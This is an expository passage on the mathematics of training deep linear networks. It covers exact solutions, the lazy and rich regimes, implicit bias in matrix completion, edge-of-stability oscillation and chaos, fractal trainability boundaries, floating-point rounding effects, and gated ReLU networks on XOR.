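Balance alone is enough for an exact solution with whitened inputs, even if the modes leak into one another. Fukumizu found the method in 1998, and Braun and colleagues extended it in 2022. They do not follow the weights themselves. They follow a larger matrix R, which contains the network's function W₂W₁ together with W₁ᵀW₁ and W₂W₂ᵀ. For balanced weights it obeys

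τ dR/dt = FR + RF − R²

where F contains only the data matrix M and its transpose, arranged in blocks. This is a matrix Riccati equation, a type with a known solution. The competition between modes, which the 2013 solution had to avoid, is included in it.

*From Lazy to Rich* (Dominé, Anguita and colleagues, 2024) also relaxes the balance assumption. It lets W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ equal any multiple λ of the identity matrix and solves the equations exactly for every λ. Wide networks with a common type of random initialization come close to meeting this condition. The inputs must still be white, and the hidden layer must be exactly as wide as the smaller of the input and output layers.

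One can see what λ does from a single mode. Now b² − a² = λ, and the learned strength u = ab changes at the rate (a² + b²)(s − u)/τ. Writing a² + b² in terms of λ and u gives

τ du/dt = √(λ² + 4u²) (s − u)

If λ is zero, the square root is 2u and the curve is the sigmoid of the rich regime. If λ is large, the square root is nearly constant and the curve is an exponential approach, as in a single-layer network. Every value in between gives a mixture. For the worked example, starting from 0.001, the times to half strength are:

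| λ | Strength 3 | Strength 1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 3.45 | 2.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.79 | 1.81 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 0.034 | 0.035 | 1.0 |

The shorter times further down overstate the speedup, since larger weights also require a smaller learning rate. At λ = 20, learning the mode of strength 1 raises b only from 4.472 to 4.478 and a from nearly zero to 0.22. The weights barely move, so this is the lazy regime, and the network no longer learns strong modes before weak ones. Training can therefore be lazy rather than rich even when the weights are small overall, if one layer starts much larger than the other.

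In these unbalanced networks, the layer with large weights stays generic, while the layer with small weights takes on the structure of the task. The shape of the network matters too. If it narrows from input to output, a large positive λ makes training lazy throughout, but a large negative λ makes it lazy at first and rich later. (Some researchers have proposed a late shift of this kind as the cause of grokking.)

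Imbalance also determines whether a network can reverse what it has learned. Suppose a balanced network has learned a mode of strength s, so that a = b, and the targets then change sign. The required strength is now −s, so a and b shrink together towards zero, a saddle point where both layers stop changing. In exact arithmetic the network never gets past this point, and in simulations it does so only through rounding errors, after a very long delay. If λ is not zero, u is still changing at the rate −|λ|s/τ when it reaches zero, so it continues to −s. Dominé and colleagues prove that reversal always succeeds in this case.

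### Random batches

In practice, each training step uses a random batch of examples, which makes the gradient noisy. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026) add this noise to the equations in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*. They assume whitened Gaussian inputs and weights that stay balanced and aligned with the modes, and derive a separate equation for each mode, with a random term whose size depends on the current weights. These equations are exact for a continuous random process, which only approximates the discrete steps of a real run.

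The noise along a mode is small near a saddle, where the weights that multiply it are small. It peaks while the network is still learning the mode. If the targets contain no errors, the noise disappears at the end of learning, because a network that fits every example has a zero gradient on every batch. This kind of noise changes the timing of learning but not the outcome. In simulations, the modes appeared later than they did without noise, but in the same order. If the targets contain random errors, the noise persists and the final strengths fluctuate around their solution.

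Corlouer and colleagues found the same qualitative behaviour in networks that were neither balanced nor aligned. They also cite work on diagonal linear networks, where noise leads to sparser solutions, so their conclusion that noise matters little may not hold even for other linear networks.

### Random directions in high dimensions

The two-layer formula fitted simulations from random weights, even though it assumes weights aligned with the modes of the data. Martin, Bach and Biroli (2026) explain why in *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks*, for networks whose numbers of inputs, hidden neurons and outputs grow in proportion. They start one layer at zero and the other at a small random matrix with orthogonal columns. A number ρ sets the scale of these starting weights.

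Training then has two phases. In the first, the network's directions turn towards those of the data, while its singular values stay near zero and the loss does not change. The length of this phase does not depend on ρ. In the second, the singular values grow on a timescale of log(1/ρ). After a time c·log(1/ρ), the network has learned all modes stronger than 1/(2c), provided it has enough hidden neurons. With ρ = 10⁻⁸, a mode of strength 3 would appear at about t = 3.1 and one of strength 1 at about t = 9.2. When the starting weights are small, the network therefore removes most of the misalignment before the loss starts to fall.

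With a finite number of modes, training moves from saddle to saddle in the second phase. In the high-dimensional limit, the modes are so closely spaced that the separate drops in the loss merge into one smooth decline. A network can therefore learn one mode at a time and still have a smooth loss curve. The results are exact in the limit, and simulations with 500 inputs follow them closely. The theory requires whitened inputs and a rather special random start, and it describes only how the network fits its training data, so it doesn't cover performance on new data.

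### A penalty on large weights

Developers often keep the weights small by adding to the loss a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. Ladewig, Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Cascading Through the Hierarchy*, study where training can end when this penalty has strength β. Their formulas hold only when the input correlations and the input-output correlations have the same directions, as they do for whitened inputs.

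For one balanced mode in a two-layer network, the penalised loss is (s − u)² + 2βu, which is lowest at u = s − β when β is less than s. The penalty therefore lowers each mode's final strength by β, or to zero if β is at least s. In the worked example, the final strengths would be 2.5 and 0.5 at β = 0.5, and the weaker one would fall continuously to zero as β rose to 1. As β increases, the network loses its weakest modes first, the reverse of the order in which it would have learned them.

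In deeper networks, modes disappear abruptly as the penalty increases. With three weight matrices, the penalised loss is (s − a³)² + 3βa². For s = 1, the best solution's strength drops from 0.5 to zero as β passes 0.397. Close to a = 0, the quadratic penalty outweighs the gain from the cubic term, so the all-zero point is a local minimum for every positive β. When β is below 0.397, it is a false minimum, because a better solution exists elsewhere. The theorem that linear networks have no false minima therefore does not apply to deep networks with even a weak penalty of this common kind, and training from small enough weights can end with nothing learned.

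### When the data leave the answer open

In the examples without a penalty, the data determined the best-fitting function, and the starting weights normally affected only the path to it. In matrix completion, the task is to fill in the missing entries of a table, such as viewers' ratings of films, from the observed ones. The observed entries are the training data and the missing ones are the test data. A linear network can fill in the table by adjusting its product W₂W₁ until it matches the observed entries. Infinitely many matrices match them, so the data do not determine a single function, and the matrix that the network learns depends on the training procedure. The procedure's tendency to produce some of these matrices rather than others is called its implicit bias.

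If the true matrix has low rank, an older method often recovers it exactly from enough entries. It picks the matrix with the smallest nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) among those that match the known entries. Gunasekar and colleagues, in *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization* (2017), found that gradient descent on a two-layer factorisation tends towards this minimum-norm matrix even when nothing limits the rank. It did not always reach that matrix exactly, and how close it came depended on the step size and the starting weights. They conjectured that the result becomes exact as both go to zero, and proved this for a special class of measurements.

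Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, found a reason for doubt in the proof itself. It works equally well for any number of layers, which would suggest that depth doesn't affect the answer, but depth did affect it in their experiments. They hid most entries of random 100-by-100 matrices of rank 5 or 10 and trained factorisations with two, three and four weight matrices. When few entries were visible, the deeper factorisations recovered the missing entries much more accurately.

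They then compared the trained networks with the solution of smallest nuclear norm. When many entries were visible, all the networks matched that solution. When few were visible, the networks reached matrices with a larger nuclear norm but a lower effective rank, a smoothed count of the non-negligible singular values. The agreement that had seemed to support the conjecture came from cases with many visible entries. With that many entries, the matrix with the smallest nuclear norm is also the one with the lowest rank, so no experiment on those cases could have distinguished the two explanations.

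Arora and colleagues also derived how the singular values of the product change in training, for any smooth enough loss and balanced starting weights. Each singular value σ changes at a rate proportional to σ^(2−2/D), the same power as in the depth equation. Large singular values therefore grow faster while small ones stay small, and this effect is stronger in deeper networks. They suspected that no norm could describe the result of training, but had no proof.

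### The two-by-two counterexample

Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, supplied the proof with a matrix of four entries. Three of them are observed:

- top right: 1
- bottom left: 1
- bottom right: 0

The top left entry, x, is missing. The nuclear norm is smallest when x = 0, where it equals 2, so x should be 0 if the conjecture holds.

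The argument uses the determinant, which for a two-by-two matrix is the product of the diagonal entries minus the product of the other two. Its absolute value equals the product of the singular values. Under Arora and colleagues' equation, a singular value close to zero changes at a rate at most proportional to itself, so it cannot reach zero in a finite time. The determinant therefore can't reach zero either, so its sign stays the same throughout training.

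Every matrix that fits the observations has determinant x·0 − 1·1 = −1. If the starting weights give a positive determinant, training has to approach these matrices while the determinant stays above zero. When the two off-diagonal entries have reached 1 and the bottom right entry is a small positive number ε, a positive determinant requires xε > 1, so x must be larger than 1/ε.

| Bottom right entry ε | Loss | x must exceed | Nuclear norm must exceed |
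|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 10 | 10.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.00005 | 100 | 100.01 |
| 0.001 | 0.0000005 | 1,000 | 1,000.001 |

As the loss goes to zero, x grows without bound, and so does every norm, because no norm can stay bounded while an entry of the matrix goes to infinity. Every exact solution has rank 2, but the larger x is, the closer the solution is to rank 1. At x = 100, for example, the singular values are about 100.01 and 0.01.

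Under the usual random starts, the determinant is positive with probability one half, because flipping the sign of one row gives an equally likely start whose determinant has the opposite sign. Making the weights smaller doesn't change the sign, so starting closer to zero doesn't change this probability. The result holds for two or more weight matrices trained by gradient flow from balanced weights, provided the loss goes to zero. Razin and Cohen prove that the loss does go to zero for two matrices whose product starts as a small multiple of the identity. For other starts they rely on experiments, in which x grew as the loss fell, and grew further with smaller steps, smaller starting weights and more layers. Each run eventually left the predicted curve, so with ordinary settings x becomes large rather than infinite.

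The formal conjecture applies only if training converges to a definite matrix. Here it doesn't, so this example doesn't strictly refute the conjecture. Razin and Cohen largely address this by changing the observed 0 to a small number. If it is 0.01, a positive determinant forces x to be at least 100, while the smallest nuclear norm that fits the observed entries is still 2. *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization* (2020) gives a second counterexample, in which training does converge to a definite matrix. Six entries of a four-by-four matrix are visible, each either 1 or 100. The smallest nuclear norm that fits them is 400, achieved by a matrix of rank 2. Gradient flow from vanishingly small weights instead converges to a matrix of rank 1, whose nuclear norm is 20,002.

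Razin and Cohen suggest low rank as a better description of what training prefers, and *Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank* (2024) takes the same view. This description fits training from small weights, in which the rank rises only until the network fits the data. But training can't always find the lowest possible rank, because doing so is computationally hard in the worst case. Razin and Cohen more cautiously describe gradient descent as a local search for low rank.

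## Finite learning rates and finite precision

The exact solutions for linear networks mostly assume gradient flow and exact arithmetic, whereas a real program takes finite steps and rounds its numbers. These differences matter little at a small enough learning rate, but at a larger one training can become chaotic, even in a linear network with two weights.

### The stability limit

Close to a minimum, a smooth loss is shaped like a bowl. For a single weight x with its minimum at zero, the bowl is L = ½hx², where h is the curvature. The slope is hx, so one step of gradient descent gives

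new x = x − ηhx = (1 − ηh)x

Every step multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηh. The distance shrinks if this factor lies between −1 and 1, which means that h must be below 2/η. For a curvature of 20:

| η | Factor per step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.6 | Steady approach |
| 0.05 | 0 | Arrives in one step |
| 0.09 | −0.8 | Overshoots every time, but converges |
| 0.11 | −1.2 | Overshoots further every time |

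With many weights, the bowl has several perpendicular directions, each with its own curvature and its own factor. As η increases, the most curved direction becomes unstable first. The curvature in that direction is called the sharpness, and it is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives. Gradient descent can settle at a minimum only if the sharpness there is below 2/η, a limit that gradient flow does not have. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) traces the threshold used in recent research on large learning rates to this one-line calculation.

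The limit explains the behaviour of the small ReLU network at the start. At its solution w₁ = v₁ = √2, the sharpness is 20, so η has to be below 0.1. The run with η = 0.05 had a factor of zero, which is why its loss fell so fast. The run with η = 0.3 failed because its learning rate was three times the limit.

*Learning Dynamics of Deep Linear Networks Beyond the Edge of Stability* (Ghosh, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) shows that a balanced mode of strength s in a linear network with D weight matrices has sharpness D·s^(2−2/D). A mode of strength 3 therefore needs a learning rate η below 0.33 with two matrices and below 0.15 with three.

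### Oscillation and period doubling

When the learning rate is above the limit, the weights of a linear network can overshoot the minimum without diverging, because the loss is not quadratic and its curvature changes with distance from the minimum. If the loss were quadratic, the weights would diverge.

Hofmann (2026), in *The Map Behind the Flow*, works this out for a case equivalent to one balanced mode of strength 1 in a two-layer network. Both layers have the same weight x, and a step gives

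new x = x − ηx(x² − 1)

The minima are at x = 1 and x = −1. What training does depends on η:

| η | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.828 | Converges, and the loss falls at every step |
| 0.828 to 1 | Converges, but the loss can rise on some steps |
| 1 to 1.236 | Alternates between two values for ever |
| 1.236 to 1.302 | Cycles through 4 values, then 8, then 16 and so on |
| 1.302 to 2 | Chaotic, with some ranges of regular cycles |
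| Above 2 | Diverges from nearly every start |

The corresponding learning rates for a mode of strength s are these values divided by s. In the earlier example with modes of strength 3 and 1, a learning rate of 0.35 exceeds the limit for the strong mode but not for the weak one. With balanced weights, the learned strength of the strong mode then alternates between 2.29 and 3.57, while the weak mode settles at 1. Ghosh and colleagues prove that such oscillations stay within a limited number of modes, which the learning rate determines. They also observed the same sequence of doublings, ending in chaos, in a linear network with three weight matrices. *Beyond the Edge of Stability via Two-step Gradient Updates* (Chen and Bruna, 2022) had already reported alternation between two values for matrix factorisation.

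During the alternation, the sharpness is below 2/η at one point and above it at the other. At η = 1.1, for example, 2/η is 1.82 and the two sharpness values are 0.99 and 2.74. *State-Dependent Lyapunov Analysis of Rank-1 Matrix Factorization* (2026) derives the same pattern, with the average sharpness close to 2/η.

At η = 2, Hofmann's map has an exact solution even though it is chaotic. If we write x as √2·cos θ, each step triples the angle θ, apart from a change of sign. To find x after 100 steps, we can multiply the starting θ by 3¹⁰⁰. But this also multiplies any error in θ by 3¹⁰⁰, so we need to know the starting weight to about 48 decimal places. Even with the exact formula, an error of 10⁻¹⁶, roughly the rounding error of a standard double-precision number, makes the forecast useless after about 34 steps.

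Finite steps also break the conservation law that the exact solutions relied on. One step of gradient descent multiplies the imbalance a² − b² between the two layers by 1 − η²e², where e is the remaining error s − ab. When the learning rate is below the stability limit, e goes to zero and the imbalance stops shrinking, often while it is still far from zero. Above the limit, e keeps oscillating and does not go to zero. Ghosh and colleagues prove that the imbalance then falls to zero if the learning rate is somewhat above the limit and the starting weights are small enough.

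### The exact critical step size

Hofmann's map starts with the two layers equal. Liang and Montúfar (2025), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes*, solve the convergence problem for almost any start. The task is to write a number y as a product u·v, where u and v can be single numbers or vectors, by gradient descent on the loss ½(u·v − y)². In network terms, this is a two-layer linear network with one input and one output. They prove that training converges to a minimum if η is below the following value and fails to converge if η is above it:

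η* = the smaller of 1/|y| and 8 / (N + √(N² − 16y(u·v − y)))

Here N is the initial value of |u|² + |v|². The term 1/|y| appears because the flattest minimum has sharpness 2|y|, so no minimum is stable above a learning rate of 1/|y|. The other term depends on the initial weights, because weights that start too large overshoot by more and more.

If y = 1, u = 3 and v = 1, then N is 10 and u·v − y is 2, so the square root is √(100 − 32) = 8.246. The second term is 8/18.246 = 0.438, which is smaller than 1/|y| = 1, so the critical step size is about 0.44. With η = 0.4, the first step raises the loss from 2 to 8.3, but training still converges to u = 0.58 and v = 1.72.

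We can use the formula to predict whether training will converge, but near the critical step size it is much harder to predict where it will converge. The runs in the next table all use a learning rate of 0.43 and start with v = 1, and only the starting value of u changes.

| Starting u | Final u | Final v | Final sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.000 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 2.00 |
| 3.010 | 0.95 | 1.05 | 2.01 |
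| 3.020 | 0.66 | 1.52 | 2.75 |
| 3.025 | 0.82 | 1.21 | 2.15 |
| 3.028 | −0.70 | −1.44 | 2.55 |
| 3.030 | Does not converge | | |

Under gradient flow, all six starts would end with u between 2.85 and 2.88 and v at about 0.35.

Liang and Montúfar prove that this sensitivity persists at every scale. However small a region we draw around a starting point on the boundary between convergence and divergence, it contains some starting points that lead to minima with arbitrarily large weights and others that lead to the saddle where u and v are both zero. Measuring a starting point on the boundary more precisely therefore does not narrow down the outcome.

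Minima with sharpness above 2/η are unstable, and a random start has probability zero of reaching one of them or the saddle, so those outcomes would never occur in practice. But a second theorem shows that when the start is drawn at random from even a tiny region around a boundary point, the final sharpness can fall anywhere between its smallest possible value and 2/η, with positive probability for every part of that range. For y = 1 and η = 0.43, the range is 2 to 4.65.

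The number of distinguishable training runs also grows quickly. Two runs are distinguishable if they are further apart than a fixed small distance at some point in the first n steps. The count is the largest number of starts whose runs are all distinguishable from one another, and the topological entropy is the exponential rate at which this count grows with n. The entropy is zero for a system whose runs settle down in a regular way. Here it is at least log 3, so the count grows roughly as 3ⁿ or faster, and 3ⁿ is about 3.5 billion after 20 steps.

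This unpredictability concerns only the weights. Every minimum of this problem has u·v = y, so if two runs converge, their networks compute the same function, even when their weights have opposite signs. Someone who needed only the network's output could predict it perfectly from the critical step size and y. The unpredictability would matter to someone who wanted to analyse the weights or train the network further on another task.

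The results extend to matrices if the starting weights keep the modes separate, as multiples of the identity matrix do. Each mode then has its own critical step size, and the smallest is the critical step size for the whole network. No proof exists for general starting matrices, but simulations showed the same sensitivity near the boundary of convergence.

### Folding

Hofmann's map at η = 2, where new x = 3x − 2x³, is chaotic because each step stretches the interval from −1.41 to 1.41 to three times its length and folds it back onto itself. As x increases from −1.41 to −0.71, the new value falls from 1.41 to −1.41. It climbs back to 1.41 as x reaches 0.71, then falls again to −1.41. Every point inside the interval therefore has three possible predecessors. Zero, for example, can come from −1.22, 0 or 1.22. The stretching separates neighbouring weights, while the folding brings together weights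 that were far apart. After n steps there are 3ⁿ layers, and predicting the result requires knowing which layer the starting weight was in.

Liang and Montúfar show that gradient descent on two weights similarly maps a region of the plane containing the convergence boundary onto a larger region that includes the original one, covering it three times. The boundary maps onto itself, and points on it move along it in an apparently random way. Gradient descent that starts close to the boundary follows this motion for a while before it moves inwards and converges. Where it leaves the boundary affects which minimum it reaches.

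They also prove that, for networks of any size with polynomial activation functions, the parameter space divides into regions on which a gradient descent step is evenly many-to-one or one-to-one, meaning that each point in a region's image is reached from the same number of points in that region. This holds for all but finitely many learning rates, excluding a set of weights with probability zero. The result is weaker than a proof of chaos because it doesn't show that any of these regions maps onto a larger one containing it, or that any of them contains a boundary of convergence.

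### A penalty makes convergence itself unpredictable

Without a penalty, the starting points that converge form a smooth oval, up to exceptions with probability zero. This changes when the loss includes a penalty on large weights, here (β/2)(|u|² + |v|²). The penalty removes the minima with large weights. When u and v are single numbers, y = 1 and β = 0.1, only two minima remain, at u = v = 0.95 and u = v = −0.95.

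Liang and Montúfar prove that the boundary is instead a fractal, a shape with detail at every scale. In the coordinates u·v and |u|² + |v|², it consists of three smaller, distorted copies of itself, each of which consists of three more. This makes it hard to predict whether training from a starting point near the boundary will converge. If it does, it ends at either the nearest or the farthest minimum, and near some points on the boundary both outcomes occur arbitrarily close together.

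The box-counting dimension, which is 1 for a smooth curve and 2 for a shape that fills an area, measures this difficulty. Liang and Montúfar estimate it numerically as 1.249 for this boundary. Knowing the start ten times more precisely normally makes wrong predictions ten times rarer when the boundary is smooth, but only about 5.6 times rarer when its dimension is 1.249.

### Experiments with other networks

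The proofs don't cover ReLU networks, so Liang and Montúfar trained some on 50 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, with 25 from each of two classes. For one network, with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, they used the same starting weights each time and varied the learning rate η. At lower learning rates, the final sharpness followed a smooth curve close to the stability limit, 2/η. At higher ones, training became chaotic, and the final sharpness varied erratically across nearly the full range below 2/η. A network can therefore train near the stability limit without being chaotic.

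They also trained a network with 25 neurons in each hidden layer from 90,000 starting points on a two-dimensional slice of its weight space. The starting points that led to good solutions, poor solutions and divergence formed fractal patterns. Unlike in the factorisation problem, the final loss varied as well as the weights, so the trained networks did not all compute the same function. But the evidence comes from very small data sets, and a picture with limited resolution can't prove that a pattern continues at every scale.

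A well-known earlier experiment used much higher magnification. In *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal*, Sohl-Dickstein (2024) gave the two layers of a small network separate learning rates and tested which combinations made training diverge. The network had 16 inputs, 16 hidden neurons and one output, and a typical run lasted 500 steps. Each picture shows the outcomes for a 4,096 by 4,096 grid of combinations, all with the same data and starting weights. Each sequence has about 50 pictures, with the magnification doubling each time until the limits of double-precision numbers become visible.

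There were six conditions:

- tanh neurons, with all the data used at every step
- ReLU neurons
- no activation function (a deep linear network)
- random batches of 16 examples
- a single training example
- a different pair of settings, the average starting weight and a learning rate shared by both layers

The boundary looked fractal in all six, over more than ten orders of magnitude, so two learning rates that agreed to ten decimal places could still have opposite outcomes. Sohl-Dickstein was surprised that the noise from random batches did not blur the fine structure. The result for the linear network shows that this sensitivity doesn't require nonlinear neurons.

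Sohl-Dickstein chose the places to magnify by hand, and warns that this biases the pictures. Parts of the boundary may not be fractal. For example, if the first layer's learning rate is close to zero, only the second layer trains, so the problem becomes ordinary linear regression, which has a simple closed-form solution.

Liu (2024), in *Complex fractal trainability boundary can arise from trivial non-convexity*, looked for the simplest loss that would produce a fractal boundary. Gradient descent on x² has a simple boundary at η = 1, above which it diverges. Liu added a ripple, ε·cos(2πx/ℓ), to this loss and tested up to 2³² intervals of learning rates. The boundary stayed simple when the ripple was too weak to make the loss non-convex. It became fractal at about the point where the curvature first turned negative, which happens when ε/ℓ² exceeds 1/(2π²), about 0.05. These results are numerical,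 but they fit the linear network's behaviour, since its loss is non-convex even though it has no false minima.

There is less evidence for language models. Torkamandi (2025), in *Mapping the Edge of Chaos*, trained a small transformer, the type of network behind large language models, with 95,973 weights to predict the next character in Shakespeare. The experiment varied two learning rates, one for the attention layers and one for the rest of the network. The box-counting dimension of the boundary ranged from 1.54 to 1.98, depending on the region and the magnification.

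In Sohl-Dickstein's pictures, divergence meant that the loss grew, but Torkamandi counted a run as converged if its recent losses averaged below 0.4, had dropped enough and varied little. Minor fluctuations can put a run that ends near such a cut-off on either side of it. If this scattered points across a picture, the picture would have a dimension near 2 at any magnification, and the scatter would be hard to tell from a boundary between stable and unstable training. Torkamandi did not have the computing resources to test larger models.

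### Training well inside the boundary

These findings concern learning rates near the limit for convergence. Well below that limit, training on the same problems is predictable. Liang and Montúfar prove that, with the penalty included, gradient descent reaches the nearest minimum from almost every starting point if the learning rate is below a second, smaller threshold. For u = 3, v = 1, y = 1 and β = 0.1, training converges whenever η is below 0.429 and reaches the nearest minimum whenever η is below 0.215, so a learning rate of half the convergence limit is low enough to remove the unpredictability. *Global Stability and Loss Convergence in Matrix Factorization* (2026) proves that the loss converges for a wider class of factorisation problems, including those with cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification.

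Developers can't always keep the learning rate far below the stability limit, because larger steps make training faster. Sohl-Dickstein notes that the best-performing settings are typically close to instability. Hofmann shows that in wide linear networks the best learning rate can exceed the stability limit of the strongest mode. Sharpness can also change during training, and later experiments found that it often rises to about 2/η, so a learning rate that starts well below the limit may not stay there.

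### Rounding

Computers usually store the numbers in a neural network in floating-point form, as a fraction and an exponent with a fixed number of binary digits. The common 32-bit format has 23 digits for the fraction and 8 for the exponent. Its smallest ordinary positive number is 2⁻¹²⁶, or about 10⁻³⁸. Some software replaces anything smaller with zero, which makes the gap between zero and 2⁻¹²⁶ about 8 million times as wide as the gap between 2⁻¹²⁶ and the next number up.

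At this scale, the result of a sum can depend on the order of addition. OpenAI gives the example of adding 2.5m, −1.6m and m, which should make 1.9m. Adding the first two gives 0.9m, which becomes zero, so the total is m. Starting with the last two gives −0.6m, which also becomes zero, so the total is 2.5m.

In *Nonlinear computation in deep linear networks* (2017), OpenAI used this effect to make a linear network compute a nonlinear function, which is impossible in theory. The network had three weight matrices and two hidden layers of 512 neurons each. The code scaled the network's signals down by a factor of 2¹²⁵, so that many of them fell into the range where rounding to zero matters. Rounding then acted as an activation function, because it changed small signals but not larger ones.

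Ordinary training could not exploit this. It calculates slopes with the chain rule, which treats the network as exactly linear. OpenAI therefore used evolution strategies, a method that makes random changes to the weights, runs the network and estimates the slope from the measured losses. These measurements include the effects of rounding. The results on the MNIST digits were:

| Training method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
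|---|---|---|
| Chain rule | 94% | 92% |
| Evolution strategies | Over 99% | 96.7% |

The comparison changes both the training method and the use of rounding, so it does not isolate the effect of rounding. But no training method can make a truly linear network compute a nonlinear function, and linear classifiers usually achieve about 92% on these digits, so OpenAI's explanation is plausible. The theorem that a deep linear network can compute only what a single matrix could is still correct, but it assumes real numbers, which the machine's floating-point arithmetic only approximates.

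This network was built to make rounding matter. Signals in an ordinary network are far larger than 10⁻³⁸, and rounding changes them by less than one part in ten million. Even so, a theorem about real numbers doesn't automatically apply to the program. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (2025) points out that earlier proofs about which functions networks can represent assume exact arithmetic, so they don't extend to floating-point networks. It gives a new proof that accounts for rounding. The order in which a computer adds numbers also affects the result, and *Expressive Power of Floating-Point Neural Networks with Arbitrary Reduction Orders* (2026) extends such proofs to any order of addition and to activation functions that the hardware computes only approximately.

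Rounding differences become important when training is chaotic. Suppose two computers run the same code with the same data and random numbers, but add up the terms of a sum in different orders. Their weights may then differ by one part in ten million after the first step. Well inside the boundary of convergence, later steps do not amplify this difference much. If each step triples it, as in Hofmann's map at η = 2, the two runs are unrelated after about 15 steps. A repeat run then predicts the outcome only if it performs every addition in the same order.

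## What nonlinear neurons change

Rounding errors aside, a deep linear network can compute only linear functions of its input, and most tasks require nonlinear ones. Activation functions such as ReLU remove this limit, but the method used to solve the equations for linear networks no longer works once they are added.

### Training equations with gates

Consider a network with one output and one hidden layer. Neuron k has a list of incoming weights wₖ and a single outgoing weight vₖ, so the output is

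f(x) = Σₖ vₖ max(0, wₖ·x)

Let the gate gₖ(x) be 1 when wₖ·x is positive (the neuron is on) and 0 otherwise (it is off). The neuron's output is then gₖ(x)(wₖ·x). For half the squared error, added up over the training examples, gradient flow is

τ dwₖ/dt = vₖ Σᵢ gₖ(xᵢ) eᵢ xᵢ

τ dvₖ/dt = Σᵢ gₖ(xᵢ) eᵢ (wₖ·xᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the remaining error on example i, its target yᵢ minus the network's output. Writing out this error in the first equation gives

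τ dwₖ/dt = vₖ (Mₖ − Σⱼ vⱼ Kₖⱼ wⱼ)

where Mₖ is the sum of gₖ(xᵢ) yᵢ xᵢ over the examples, and Kₖⱼ is the sum of gₖ(xᵢ) gⱼ(xᵢ) xᵢxᵢᵀ.

If every gate stayed open, all the Mₖ would be the same, as would all the Kₖⱼ, and the equations would be linear again. With gates, each neuron has its own input-output correlation Mₖ, which includes only its active set, the examples that open its gate, and each pair of neurons has its own input correlation matrix Kₖⱼ. The linear solution relied on one set of directions that separated the modes for the whole network, but the directions that work for one gated neuron generally don't work for another. Whitening the inputs doesn't help, because inputs that are white over the whole data set are usually not white over part of it.

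The gates also depend on the weights. When training turns wₖ far enough to open or close a gate, Mₖ and Kₖⱼ jump to new values. Between jumps the network behaves like a linear one, but we can't tell which linear network it is without knowing the path of the weights, which is what we were trying to find.

### The XOR example

The smallest task that requires a nonlinearity has four examples, at the corners (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) of a square. The target is x₁·x₂, so it is 1 if the two inputs agree and −1 if they differ. This is a version of the logical operation "exclusive or" (XOR).

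The input-output correlation is

(1, 1) − (1, −1) − (−1, 1) + (−1, −1) = (0, 0)

There are no modes to learn. The best linear function outputs zero everywhere, and a linear network that starts with small weights stays close to that function.

A single ReLU neuron does receive a signal. Suppose its incoming weights (w₁, w₂) point along (1, 0.5) and its outgoing weight is positive. Its gate is open for (1, 1) and (1, −1), whose targets are 1 and −1. While the network's output is near zero, the errors are nearly equal to the targets, so the two examples push the incoming weights along (1, 1) − (1, −1) = (0, 2), which increases w₂. When w₂ overtakes w₁, the gate closes for (1, −1) and opens for (−1, 1). The push becomes (1, 1) − (−1, 1) = (2, 0), which increases w₁ and takes the weights back across the diagonal w₁ = w₂.

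The next table shows this neuron over six steps of gradient descent, starting from w = (0.010, 0.005) and v = 0.010, with a learning rate of 0.1. The weights are in thousandths.

| Step | w₁ | w₂ | Gate open for | Next push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 5.0 | (1, 1) and (1, −1) | Up |
| 1 | 10.0 | 7.0 | (1, 1) and (1, −1) | Up |
| 2 | 10.0 | 9.2 | (1, 1) and (1, −1) | Up |
| 3 | 10.0 | 11.7 | (1, 1) and (−1, 1) | Right |
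| 4 | 12.8 | 11.7 | (1, 1) and (1, −1) | Up |
| 5 | 12.8 | 14.9 | (1, 1) and (−1, 1) | Right |
| 6 | 16.6 | 14.9 | (1, 1) and (1, −1) | Up |

Smaller steps make the zigzag narrower, and under gradient flow the weights move exactly along the diagonal. The two pushes average to (1, 1), the same as the push from the example (1, 1) alone, and the neuron has in effect become a detector for one corner.

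If the outgoing weight is negative, every push reverses, and the neuron settles on (1, −1) or (−1, 1), the corners with target −1. By symmetry, a neuron with random starting weights is equally likely to reach any of the four corners. A network with four hidden neurons therefore has about a 9% chance of covering all four corners at this stage, while a network with 128 almost always does.

We can follow this neuron by hand because it has only four possible gate patterns, if we ignore weights that lie exactly on a diagonal. With 1,000 examples in general position and 10 inputs, a single neuron has about 5 × 10²¹ possible patterns.

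### Gates that are known in advance

One way round the problem is to fix the gates before training. *The Neural Race Reduction* (Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen, 2022) defines gated deep linear networks, in which the data set specifies each example's input, its target and which parts of the network are on. Each route through the network is then a deep linear network with its own correlation matrices. The whole network can compute nonlinear functions because different examples use different routes.

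For XOR, they use four pathways, each of which is on for one corner. A pathway has only one example to learn, so it has a single mode, whose strength u follows

τ du/dt = 2u(√2 − 2u)

This is again a sigmoid. Each pathway starts at 0.001 and reaches half its final strength at t = 2.32. Saxe and colleagues compared the solution with ordinary ReLU networks that had 128 hidden neurons and small random initial weights. The loss curves of ten runs stayed close to the formula, and the neurons' incoming weights fell into four groups, one for each corner.

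Besides known gates, the general solution requires that the correlation matrices of the different pathways share the same directions and that the starting weights keep the modes separate, as in the linear case. Each mode then has its own equations, in which a layer's growth is a sum over all the pathways that pass through it. A layer that many pathways share therefore learns faster than one that few use.

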